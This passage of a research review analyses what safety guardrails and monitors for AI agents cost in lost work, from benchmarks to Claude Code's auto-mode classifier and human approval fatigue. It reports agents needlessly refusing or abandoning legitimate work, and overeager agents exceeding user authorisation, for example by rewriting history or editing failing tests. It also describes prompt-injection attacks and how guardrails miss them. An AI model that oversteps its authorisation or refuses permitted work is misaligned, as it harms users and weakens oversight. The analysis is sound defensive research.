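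The loss in percentage points also depends on how well the agent works without a guardrail. In TAMAS, another of the six benchmarks, the unguarded GPT-5.6-Terra agents successfully used only 18.7% of the required tools, so even a guardrail that blocked everything could lower that figure by no more than 18.7 points. In the ToolEmu results of Wang, Ren and colleagues, an agent based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B had a utility of 7% without a guardrail and 3% with one called AgentMonitor. The drop is only four points, but that is more than half of the agent's useful work. For weak agents in particular, the share of work lost is more informative than the difference in points.

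Yu and colleagues found much larger losses when they used language models as judges. Their own guardrail, FGLGuard, is a small neural network that receives the messages agents in a team send each other and estimates which agents are behaving dangerously. Several organisations can train it together without sharing their recorded runs. To measure lost work, they set FGLGuard's threshold to allow a false-block rate of 5%, gave a team of four agents harmless exam questions, and checked the final answers.

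| Exam questions | No guardrail | Language-model judge | FGLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 45.0% | 28.6% | 43.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 57.1% | 50.7% | 56.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 41.0% | 24.5% | 38.9% |

On six such sets of harmless questions, FGLGuard lowered scores by at most 4.2 points. Language-model judges wrongly blocked 17% to 54% of this traffic and lowered scores by up to 24.4 points.

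A guardrail can exceed its target false-block rate in use. Yu and colleagues also set a 5% target for BlindGuard, a guardrail that looks for agents whose messages differ from the rest of the team's, but it blocked 12 to 30% of the harmless traffic. They say this is because BlindGuard scores each agent relative to its own team, so a threshold chosen on some teams does not carry over to others.

The amount of lost work also depends on how much a guardrail checks. On the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark, agents completed 72.5% of their tasks when FGLGuard checked only their final answers, and 66.4% when it also checked their tool calls. The safety score barely changed, from 64.5% to 65.5%.

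In the live AgentDojo test, FGLGuard reduced successful attacks from 40.1% to 23.0%, while completion of harmless tasks rose from 57.5% to 65.0%. Because blocking alone cannot make an agent better at harmless tasks, the rise is presumably due to chance or to the one rewrite that FGLGuard allows an agent after a block.

### What the test cases contain

A guardrail's false-block rate depends on the test cases used to measure it. Qwen3Guard-8B, a filter for harmful content, never intervened in the exam questions used by Yu and colleagues, so no work was lost, but it also caught almost none of the dangerous behaviour in their other tests. Wang, Ren and colleagues tried the same filter on the 176 harmless requests in AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs harmless with harmful assignments for agents. It blocked 68% of the requests, and the average task score of an agent based on GPT-4o fell from 0.79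 to 0.29. Exam questions contain little that a content filter would flag, whereas AgentHarm's harmless requests can involve the same tools as its harmful ones. A company that wants to predict its own lost work therefore needs test cases that resemble the tasks it gives its agents.

Precision, the share of flagged runs that are actually unsafe, also depends on how common unsafe runs are. *StepShield* tests a language-model judge that looks for runs in which a coding agent goes rogue. The judge's precision falls from about 60% when 8.1% of runs are rogue to under 2% when 0.1% are. Its false-block rate of 5.6% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 108 clean runs, of which the judge flagged six. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 2.6% to 11.6%. That uncertainty alone puts precision anywhere between about 42% and 76% when 8.1% of runs are rogue.

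*StepShield* also shows that a benchmark can count a false block as a catch. *StepShield* labels the exact step at which each rogue run goes wrong and records only the first step that a guardrail flags. A pattern-matching guardrail with 847 rules flagged 86% of the rogue runs, but on average its first alert came five steps before the agent had done anything wrong. In a real deployment, it would have stopped harmless work, even though the run was about to go wrong. Only 23% of its detections came at the rogue step or within the next three steps, no better than flagging a step at random. The figure for the language-model judge was 89%. A benchmark that labels only whole runs cannot distinguish these early alerts from timely ones, so it counts many of the pattern matcher's false alerts as catches.

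The label on each action also has to take into account what the user has permitted. In some tasks in Sequeira and Iqbal's data set, the user asks the agent to email a woman named Lily. In another, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, and a hidden instruction tells the agent to send Lily a message written by the attacker. The tool and the recipient are the same in both cases, but the user has authorised the email only in the first. Progent, a guardrail that relies on lists of permitted values, has to either allow Lily's address and let the attack through, or forbid it and block legitimate work. On this data set, Progent stopped 97.7% of the attacks but allowed only 69.2% of the harmless runs.

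Sequeira and Iqbal's guardrail traces where the address came from and, in doubtful cases, uses a language model to judge whether the user's request supports the action. This resolves Lily's case but not all others. If an attacker supplies a fake invoice that looks exactly like a real one, the user's request to pay the invoice seems to support the fraudulent payment too.

Permission can also change within a single task. Kachuee and colleagues describe a run in which the agents were to prepare a quiz for one student, and a later request extended the task to the individual records of all students. MAS-Guard's check on the single agent allowed the request, but a second check blocked it after comparing it with a written description of the agent's role.

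In the household benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as planner, Llama Guard wrongly blocked 2.7% of the safe tasks when it checked the user's instruction and 18.4% when it checked the robot's plan for the same tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the plan's detailed movements include verbs that look riskier out of context. A step such as "slice" or "turn on the stove" can look dangerous without the instruction to make dinner.

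### Scores that combine safety and utility

Because guardrails differ in both safety and utility, researchers often combine the two in one number to rank them. Wang, Ren and colleagues report two such scores for ToolEmu. With safety S and utility U between 0 and 1,

average = (S + U) / 2,

Libra = 1 − √( ((1 − S)² + (1 − U)²) / 2 ).

The Libra score measures how close a guardrail is to the ideal point, where safety (S) and utility (U) both equal 1. Because the shortfalls are squared, one large weakness lowers the score more than two moderate ones. For example, a guardrail with a safety of 0.9 and a utility of 0.6 has the same average, 0.75, as one with 0.75 on both. The first has a Libra score of 1 − √((0.01 + 0.16) / 2) = 0.71, while the second has 0.75.

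The choice of score can affect whether a developer would reject a guardrail. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, AgentMonitor raised safety from 0.63 to 0.89 but lowered utility from 0.54 to 0.28. The average hardly changed, going from 0.58 without the guardrail to 0.59 with it, but the Libra score fell from 0.58 to 0.48.

Each score contains an exchange rate between safety and utility that its users may never have considered. With the average, one point of utility is always worth one point of safety. With the Libra score, one point of utility is worth

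(1 − U) / (1 − S)

points of safety, so the rate changes with the guardrail's present position. At a safety of 0.9 and a utility of 0.6, it is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. SafeMCP itself, with GPT-4o as the agent, has a safety of 0.99 and a utility of 0.22, which gives a rate of 78. A further gain in safety would therefore hardly affect its Libra score, even if it prevented a serious accident. This follows from the geometry of the formula and has nothing to do with how much harm an accident would do.

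The plain average isn't neutral either. In the ToolEmu test, S and U are both shares of the same 144 runs, so the average gives equal weight to a dangerous run that the guardrail lets through (a miss) and a useful run that it blocks (a false block). This sets the *loss ratio*, the harm of one miss divided by the harm of one false block, to 1. Few people would accept that ratio if the miss deleted a database and the false block stopped an email from being sent.

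When a benchmark uses separate sets of safe and unsafe cases, the implied loss ratio depends on the base rate. *StepShield* tests its judge on equal numbers of rogue and clean runs, so the judge's accuracy of 95% gives the miss rate m and the false-block rate f equal weight. In use, with a base rate b and a loss ratio L, the expected harm per run is proportional to

b × m × L + (1 − b) × f.

The two error rates have equal weight here only if b × L = 1 − b, or L = (1 − b) / b. Choosing a guardrail by its accuracy on the balanced test therefore implies a loss ratio of 1 if half of all runs are rogue, about 11 if 8.1% are, and 999 if one in a thousand is. A ratio of 999 might be reasonable for an agent that controls a power station but far too high for one that sorts holiday photographs.

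Combining more measures into one score makes it harder to tell how much lost work is treated as equal to a given gain in defence. Wang and colleagues rank the household guardrails by the mean of five scores: two for defence, two for lost work and one for speed. False blocks count twice, once directly and once through the tasks they prevent. The speed score is 1 for the fastest guardrail in the comparison and 0 for the slowest, so a guardrail's score depends on which others are included. With GPT-4o as planner, the slowest guardrail made tasks take 4.45 times as long as they did without a guardrail. With DeepSeek-V3.2, they took 20.4 times as long. If each planner has its own scale, a guardrail that doubles the time a task takes loses about 0.29 on the speed score with GPT-4o but only about 0.05 with DeepSeek-V3.2.

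## What does one wrong block cost an agent that can try again?

Most of the household guardrails ended the task when they intervened, so their false-block rates nearly determined how much work the robot lost. A coding agent usually gets an error message instead and tries again, so the effect on its task depends on how many false blocks occur in a run and what the agent does after each one.

### From one action to a whole run

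If a filter blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the rate Anthropic reports for Claude Code's two-stage classifier, a harmless run of 100 actions has a 33% chance (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰) of at least one false block. A run of 500 actions has an 87% chance. The average number of false blocks is 0.4 in the shorter run and 2 in the longer one.

The two probabilities assume that a false block on one action doesn't change the chance of a false block on the next. In practice false blocks tend to cluster. Suppose they come in bursts of five. A run of 500 actions still contains two false blocks on average, but only 0.4 bursts, so the probability of meeting any false block falls to about 33%. The affected runs then contain about six each. Clustering is worse for an agent like Claude Code, which hands over to a person after three refusals in a row.

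Suppose a harmless run takes 500 actions, and a filter wrongly blocks each action with an independent probability of 0.4%. If any block ends the run, 87% of these runs fail. If each block only requires one extra model call, the filter adds an average of two calls to the original 500, an increase of 0.4%. A block can also redirect the agent to a different action, and then the effect on the task depends on what that action does.

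### A stricter filter that hinders less

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, analyse agents that try again after a refusal. Their filter tracks approvals, budgets and completed steps in a Petri net, a diagram where marks move between places. A human approval adds a mark and a deployment of new software removes one, so one approval cannot authorise two deployments. The filter's decision does not depend on the wording of a request, so if a hidden instruction tells the agent to deploy at once without approval, the filter blocks the deployment.

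As in Ramadge and Wonham's theory, there is one most permissive safe filter. Gu and Zhu ask how much it hinders the agent compared with stricter safe filters. They call this hindrance *intrusiveness* and measure it by the number of refusals or model calls. In each state, the agent proposes each action with a fixed probability. The state changes if the filter allows the action; otherwise it stays the same and the agent draws again from the same probabilities.

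In their main example, an agent can reach its goal directly or through a room. At the start it proposes to enter the room with probability a and to take the direct route with probability 1 − a. Inside the room it proposes an unsafe action with probability b and the exit, which leads to the goal, with probability 1 − b. Entering the room is safe, so the most permissive filter allows it and refuses only the unsafe action. A stricter filter keeps the agent out of the room. The expected numbers of model calls are

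permissive filter: 1 + a / (1 − b),

stricter filter: 1 / (1 − a).

Take a = 0.5 and b = 0.9. Under the permissive filter, the first call always succeeds and takes the agent into the room half the time. Once the agent is in the room, only one call in ten proposes the exit, so leaving takes ten calls on average. The agent therefore needs 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 calls on average. Under the stricter filter, each call has a 50% chance of proposing the direct route, so the agent needs 2 calls on average.

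The gap between the two filters' costs grows without bound as b approaches 1, because only the permissive filter's cost depends on b. If the agent can make only a fixed number of calls, the difference appears as failed runs instead. The table keeps a at 0.5 and also shows how many runs would reach a limit of ten calls without achieving the goal.

| Unsafe proposals in the room (b) | Calls, permissive | Calls, stricter | Failed runs, permissive | Failed runs, stricter |
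|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 2 | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 6 | 2 | 19.4% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 51 | 2 | 45.7% | 0.1% |

The permissive filter never makes a false block. At b = 0.9 it refuses 4.5 proposals per run on average, all of them unsafe. The stricter filter refuses one proposal per run on average, and each refusal is a false block because entering the room is harmless. Ranking the two by false blocks would therefore favour the permissive filter, even though the agent needs three times as many calls with it. Correct blocks also cause retries, and a well-placed false block can prevent many of those retries.

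To find the least intrusive safe filter, a designer needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to propose each action. The filter then compares the expected number of calls if it allows an action with the number if it refuses. Allowing the action takes one call plus the expected calls from the state it leads to. Refusing it takes one wasted call plus the expected calls from the present state. The filter refuses the action only if allowing it would take more calls. In the example, allowing the agent into the room takes 1 + 10 = 11 calls and refusing takes 1 + 2 = 3, so the filter refuses.

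This rule allows only actions that the most permissive safe filter also allows, so a wrong estimate cannot make the filter unsafe, but it can make it very intrusive. Gu and Zhu give a case where the agent nearly always proposes entering the room (a = 0.99) and hardly ever proposes anything unsafe there (b = 0.01). A designer who estimates these values as 0.5 and 0.99 will choose the stricter filter, which takes 100 calls on average instead of 2.

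They also apply the rule to an agent that releases software. It has to test a patch and scan it for security problems, in either order, before it asks for approval and deploys. Suppose that when the tests have run but the scan has not, the agent requests deployment too early with probability h at each call, perhaps because of an injected instruction. The filter always blocks these requests, but it can also prevent most of them by requiring the scan to run before the tests.

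When neither check has run, the agent proposes each with probability 42.5%, and its remaining proposals are unusable. If the filter refuses to run the tests first, the agent needs 1/0.425 = 2.35 further calls on average to propose the scan and then 1/0.85 = 1.18 to propose the tests. If the filter allows the tests, the agent needs 1/(1 − h) further calls to propose the scan. Scanning first is therefore better when

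1/(1 − h) > 2.35 + 1.18,

which means h > 43/60, or about 72%. At h = 90%, premature requests add 4.4 refusals per run under the permissive filter and 1.2 under the stricter one. At 98% they add 24.4 and still only 1.2. If the agent makes premature requests equally often after either check, fixing the order doesn't help.

A tool's design can force a safe filter to be strict. In one version of the release system, a deployment goes live automatically once it has started, even if an incident has frozen all releases in the meantime. A safe filter therefore has to refuse every deployment. Gu and Zhu make publication a separate command that the filter can refuse during a freeze, so the agent can deploy.

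All these call counts assume that the agent does not learn from refusals and cannot see which actions the filter would allow. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that a real language model may change its proposals, repeat the same call or abandon the task. In the room example, an agent that never repeated a refused action would need 1.95 calls under the permissive filter and 1.5 under the stricter one, which would nearly close the gap. The gap is large only if the agent keeps proposing the same forbidden action, which is most plausible when an injected instruction stays in its context.

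In a simulation, the agent was a script that always went on to the next step after a refusal. It completed every task despite about 1.5 refusals of harmless but premature actions per run. Because the script never gave up, the simulation doesn't measure how often a real model would.

### What agents did after a block

The August 2026 study *Influence Is Not Authority* tracked what language-model agents did after a block. The agents worked on 14 tasks with and without AttriGuard, a guardrail that compares each tool call with the call the agent would make if outside text had less influence. Matching calls go through, and others may go to a second review. The researchers also varied whether the agent read an extra instruction that agreed with the user's request or contradicted it. They ran each combination five times, for 420 runs, and checked at the end whether the effect the user had authorised,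 such as a payment to the right person, had occurred.

| Extra instruction | Authorised effect, no guardrail | Authorised effect, AttriGuard | Unauthorised effect, no guardrail | Unauthorised effect, AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Agrees with the user | 85.7% | 74.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Contradicts the user | 54.3% | 67.1% | 24.3% | 2.9% |

When there was nothing to defend against, the authorised effect occurred 9 to 11 percentage points less often with AttriGuard. When the instruction contradicted the user, it occurred 13 points more often with AttriGuard, though the 95% confidence interval runs from −11 to +39 points. The researchers had predicted that AttriGuard would harm authorised work more under a contradictory instruction than under one that agreed with the user, but they found the opposite.

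In the runs with a contradictory instruction, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of these cases the agent went on to achieve what the user had wanted. It also blocked nine authorised actions, and the authorised effect did not occur in any of those cases. A plausible reason for the difference is that an agent can still return to the user's request after an unauthorised action is blocked, but has only worse alternatives left after the correct action is blocked. The counts are small and come from only 14 tasks, but the nine cases do not fit the retry model, in which an agent that meets a refusal keeps proposing actions until it succeeds.

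Ordinary success scores can hide such losses. In 13 of the 420 runs, the benchmark counted the task as completed although the authorised effect had not occurred. In five others, it counted the task as failed although the effect had occurred.

A block can also cause a filter to miss a later unauthorised call. In the tested version of AttriGuard, one kind of intervention caused the software to skip the normal check on the next batch of tool calls. Of 168 sensitive calls in the protected runs, 18 went through unchecked for this reason, and two of these produced the unauthorised effect. The researchers traced the fault to this version and found that a small patch restored the check.

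Raising a guardrail's threshold until it makes no false blocks helps if agents rarely recover from them, but it can also make the guardrail miss most unauthorised actions. *Influence Is Not Authority* compared thresholds for a signal that scores how strongly outside text has influenced an action. With the threshold high enough to avoid all false blocks, the signal missed 62.5% to 75% of the unauthorised actions. At a threshold of zero, one of the two scoring models missed only 8% of the unauthorised actions but flagged 55% of the harmless cases, while the other missed 25% and flagged 43%.

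The signal separates the cases poorly because legitimate work also relies on outside text, such as an account number that the agent has to look up. In 24 matched cases, the researchers moved one such detail from the user's request to a tool's reply and kept the action the same. Both models gave the action a higher suspicion score in all 24. On average, this harmless change moved the score more than replacing the action with an unauthorised one did.

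The design of the block also affects how easily an agent can recover. AgentWatcher, another guardrail in the study, cancels the flagged call and deletes the tool results the agent has collected so far. On 200 test inputs, it reduced successful attacks from 16% to 0%, but task success fell from 60% to 28%. The study does not separate the effect of the deletions from that of the blocks, but an agent that loses its tool results presumably has to repeat more work.

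### When the agent gives up too early

An agent can also abandon work that nothing has blocked. Dai and Wang (2026) studied this in *AgentGuard*, using written rules that a coding agent reads before it acts. AgentGuard isn't strictly a safety filter, because it cannot intercept an action, but it shows how an agent behaves when it has to decide for itself how far a prohibition extends.

The rules are 15 guardrails that Dai and Wang condensed from 461 recorded failures of coding agents. Each one specifies when it applies, what the agent must not do, the exceptions, and what to do instead. For example, an agent fixing a bug must not change the failing test to make it pass, unless the user asked it to change the test. It should repair the program and rerun the test.

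They then tested Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, on 100 new multi-step tasks. Every task contained one trap, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. The agent attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without. Three reviewers read all 600 runs. They could tell which runs had used the rules, which may have influenced their judgements.

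| Result | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with abnormal behaviour | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Trap handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Everything done correctly | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The reviewers also judged what the rules changed in each of the 300 runs that used them. They found that the rules improved safety in 129 runs by preventing an abnormal action that the agent had taken without them. In 100 of these runs, the agent still completed all the legitimate work. Legitimate work suffered in 55 runs, of which 29 also had a safety gain, 25 had no change in safety, and one became less safe. The rules made the agent less safe in seven runs overall, six of which lost no legitimate work.

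Over half of the runs with lost work therefore began with a justified intervention. The agent avoided the trap but then dropped steps it could have carried out safely. A false-block rate would not include these losses, because avoiding the trap was correct. Dai and Wang conclude that the main remaining problem is getting the agent to continue safely after a rule has applied.

The ratio of 129 gains to 55 losses also depends on the test, in which every task contained a trap. Ordinary work contains fewer traps, so gains would be rarer. Losses might be rarer too, but probably not in the same proportion, because an agent can misapply a rule even when there is no trap.

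### Feedback instead of refusal

If agents lose work because they stop too early, a guardrail can give them guidance on how to continue. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIAD, a guardrail that gives one of three responses to each planned action. "Proceed" lets the action run, and "refuse" ends the task. "Update" returns written feedback, and the agent revises its plan and resubmits it. After three unsuccessful revisions, TRIAD stops the task.

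The middle answer, "update", is meant for tasks that are only partly unsafe. Suppose an agent is summarising a document that contains a hidden instruction to delete files. Refusing the whole task stops the attack but deprives the user of the summary. With "update", the agent receives feedback to ignore the instruction and continue with the summary.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter language model to give these answers, using examples written by a larger model. They tested it on 51 harmless tasks, each combined with 40 attacks. The table shows the results for an agent based on Qwen3-32B when the attacker's instruction was in a tool's reply. ToolSafe is an earlier guardrail that classifies each tool call as safe or unsafe and gives only a generic hint to try something safer.

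| Guardrail | Successful attacks | User's task completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| ToolSafe | 10.2% | 16.0% | 51.4% |
| TRIAD with ToolSafe's model | 4.2% | 0.6% | 94.6% |
| TRIAD before fine-tuning | 4.8% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| TRIAD after fine-tuning | 6.1% | 61.6% | 13.9% |

A chance to revise was not enough by itself. TRIAD before fine-tuning and TRIAD with ToolSafe's model used the same feedback loop but refused about nine tasks in ten. The guardrail had to be fine-tuned before it returned "update" often enough for the agent to finish most of its work.

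Fine-tuning also made attacks succeed more often. When the attack was in a tool's reply, fine-tuning raised average task completion across four agents from 26.5% to 72.7% and successful attacks from 5.4% to 7.8%, or about 19 more completed tasks for each additional successful attack. When the attack was in the user's own request, completion rose from 26.3% to 64.5% and successful attacks from 5.6% to 13.0%, or about five more completed tasks for each additional successful attack. If one successful attack is worse than 19 lost tasks, the version that refuses more is preferable in both cases, at least where attacks are this common.

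TRIAD helps less when the agent itself resists attacks. When the attack was in a tool's reply, an agent based on GPT-5.1 completed 70.4% of its tasks without a guardrail and 72.8% with TRIAD. The share of attacks that succeeded still fell from 27.4% to 11.4%.

Revisions rarely turn into long loops. Of 1,885 "update" answers, 93.4% led to a final decision at the next check, and 2.5% reached the limit. But each revision needs another plan from the agent and another check. Even an agent that never receives an "update" has to wait for the guardrail at every step.

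### When stopping is dangerous

A moving vehicle may not have time for feedback. For such cases, Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard, a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a recovery action. It learns by trial and error in a simulator which actions eventually lead to a crash or another failure.

In one experiment by Pandya and colleagues, a language model steered a simulated car between obstacles. They compared ReGuard with a version of Llama Guard that they had trained for this task and that could only stop the agent. Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, when a real car would still be moving towards the obstacle. With Llama Guard, the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. ReGuard achieved the highest success rate with each of the three language models they tested as drivers.

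Adding a recovery policy to Llama Guard hardly helped. Llama Guard had learned only to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, so its warnings often came too late to prevent one. ReGuard learned its warnings and recovery actions together and could intervene in time.

When ReGuard drove the car by itself, it succeeded in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a guardrail with exact information about the car's position and surroundings. It was also overconfident and detected only 56% of the cases where its recovery would fail.

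Doing nothing can also be harmful in an online shop. In another test, the guardrail had to bring a shopping basket under a $50 budget before a fixed checkout time. One basket started at $469.89, and the agent could remove only five items. Refusing to act would have left the user with the whole bill. ReGuard removed five items and reduced the total to $40.94. It met the budget in seven of eight starting situations, as did GPT-4o without special training, while the other models met it in four or five.

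ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably shows when an action leads to harm. Such simulators exist for many vehicles, but they are much harder to build for an agent that sends emails or changes a company's database. Pandya and colleagues also trained each guardrail for one fixed definition of safety, so changing the definition would require retraining.

### Asking a person or using a weaker model

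Retries and recovery actions do not help when the agent lacks information that only the user has. For example, an agent told to delete "old branches" cannot find out by retrying whether the user meant the copies on the server. Dai and Wang therefore count a request for clarification as the correct response to an ambiguous instruction.

A designer could decide when an agent should question the user instead of retrying by comparing the penalties for each. Gu and Zhu allow a separate penalty for each way of ending a run, including handing it to a person. In their release example, the agent can propose cancelling a deployment that has run into a freeze. The least intrusive filter allows the cancellation if its penalty is at most about 6.3 times that of a refusal. Above that, the filter refuses the cancellation, and the agent keeps proposing until the freeze ends.

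A developer can also pass a suspicious request to a less capable model. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards send queries on some topics to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively, knowing that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It says they redirect queries in less than 5% of sessions on average. This isn't a false-block rate, because it counts sessions whether or not the redirected query was harmless.

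*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how safeguards affected test scores. On the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks the safeguards diverted to it. The overall pass rate was 22.0%. If that rate is a simple average over all tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them. Refusing those tasks would have reduced the overall rate to about 19%, so using the weaker model avoided most of the loss. This estimate is rough because the diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest.

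An average over all sessions is a poor guide to how the safeguards affect users whose work often triggers them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.2% to 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. On cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because the safeguards divert the work so effectively. A security engineer therefore loses nearly all of the stronger model's advantage on these tasks, although someone who would otherwise have used Opus 4.8 loses little.

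One flag can also affect many later requests. According to an Anthropic help page, a conversation in Anthropic's own apps stays with Opus after a switch unless the user changes the model back. If the tenth of 50 requests were flagged and the user didn't switch back, 41 requests would go to the weaker model. Switching back may trigger the safeguards again because the original request is still in the conversation. The later model Claude Opus 5 diverts cybersecurity requests less often, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, but its safeguards also check files, search results and memory, so an agent that reads a lot during a long run has many chances to trigger them.

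Users can respond to a switch only if they can see it. Fable 5 at first diverted some requests about developing advanced AI models without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that, after researchers complained, Anthropic said it would make these switches visible and return a reason to developers who use the API. A user who knows the reason can rephrase a harmless request or choose another tool. Explanations can also help an attacker, and Gu and Zhu warn that even a bare refusal reveals something. An injected instruction could make the agent attempt a protected action, then pass on what it learned from the refusal through a later call that the filter allows.

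## What do the two errors cost people who work with a coding agent?

A coding agent that asks permission before every command leaves each safety decision to its user, who may stop reading the requests carefully after the first few dozen. An automatic guardrail saves the user this work, but it blocks some safe actions and misses some harmful ones. Claude Code offers both arrangements, and Anthropic has published figures on both errors for the automatic one, called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a safer alternative to turning all checks off. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan.

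### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic, auto mode runs actions that cannot change anything, such as opening a file or searching the code, without a check. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review and reverse them with version control. All other actions go to a classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web downloads and changes to files outside the project.

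The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second reasons step by step about the same material before making the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so few require the extra computation of the second.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removes the results of earlier commands because they may contain hostile instructions. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the commands, which had the fewest misses but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. Even in the chosen design, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

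Claude Code hands over to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If it has no user interface, it ends the run instead. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 checks of harmless actions on average, so false blocks alone should rarely trigger the session limit.

### What 52 dangerous actions can settle

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026. An action is "overeager" if the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

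| Error and test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage releases about 810 of the 850 calls that the first stage would have blocked. It also lets through about five or six more of the 52 overeager actions.

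The miss rate is very uncertain. If 17% means 9 misses out of 52, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The count of nine is itself inferred from the percentage. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, because the first stage's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52 (three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%). The false-block rate is much more precise, because 40 blocks in 10,000 calls give an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

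Neither interval accounts for how Anthropic collected the cases. The 52 actions come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. If those are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher. The 10,000 calls come from Anthropic employees, whose work may differ from a customer's. By default, the classifier treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted. Organisations can list other trusted repositories, storage locations and domains so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work, and a company that has not done so would probably see more false blocks.

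In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user may ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the recorded history of those changes. Anthropic tried to correct this with new instructions to the classifier, but each one it tried did more harm than good.

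Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise run the agent unchecked. It calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action. The classifier's value therefore depends on how carefully people review in practice.

### How constant prompts lead to fewer checks

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's August 2026 report. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because if one requested action in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests. Users also reject plans because they are poor, not only because they are dangerous.

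Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off, and 62% of users have either turned them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% may include users who exempted only one harmless command. But many exemptions that users write themselves cover any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice allows almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad exemptions.

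*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of employees let Codex, the company's coding agent, run every command that begins with "python". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval prompt had not given enough information to judge the command. For instance, a prompt may show only a script's name, not what the script will do.

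Surveys outside the two companies suggest that inattention is common even among users who keep permission prompts on. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. They found that 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One developer they interviewed felt that the prompts defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

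*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%). Those working on safety-critical systems also did so more often than others for six of seven types of action. Both surveys rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

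### The experiment with planted commands

Anthropic's August report also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

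| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

These testers were so inattentive that having them review every command auto mode allowed would have raised the number of catches only from 937 to 943.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. That looks like fatigue, though testers who answered 50 prompts may have worked faster or less carefully from the start. Fatigue within a session can't be the main reason testers missed so many dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early on.

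A system that asks about everything can still let most dangerous commands through. For a rough estimate, suppose users stop 13.6% of dangerous commands when prompted, and a quarter of sessions have no prompts. If dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session, users stop only about 10% of them overall.

Ordinary users would probably not do quite so badly. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it chose the dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose and may not have known what was normal in that environment. The experiment also measured only misses, so a guardrail that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

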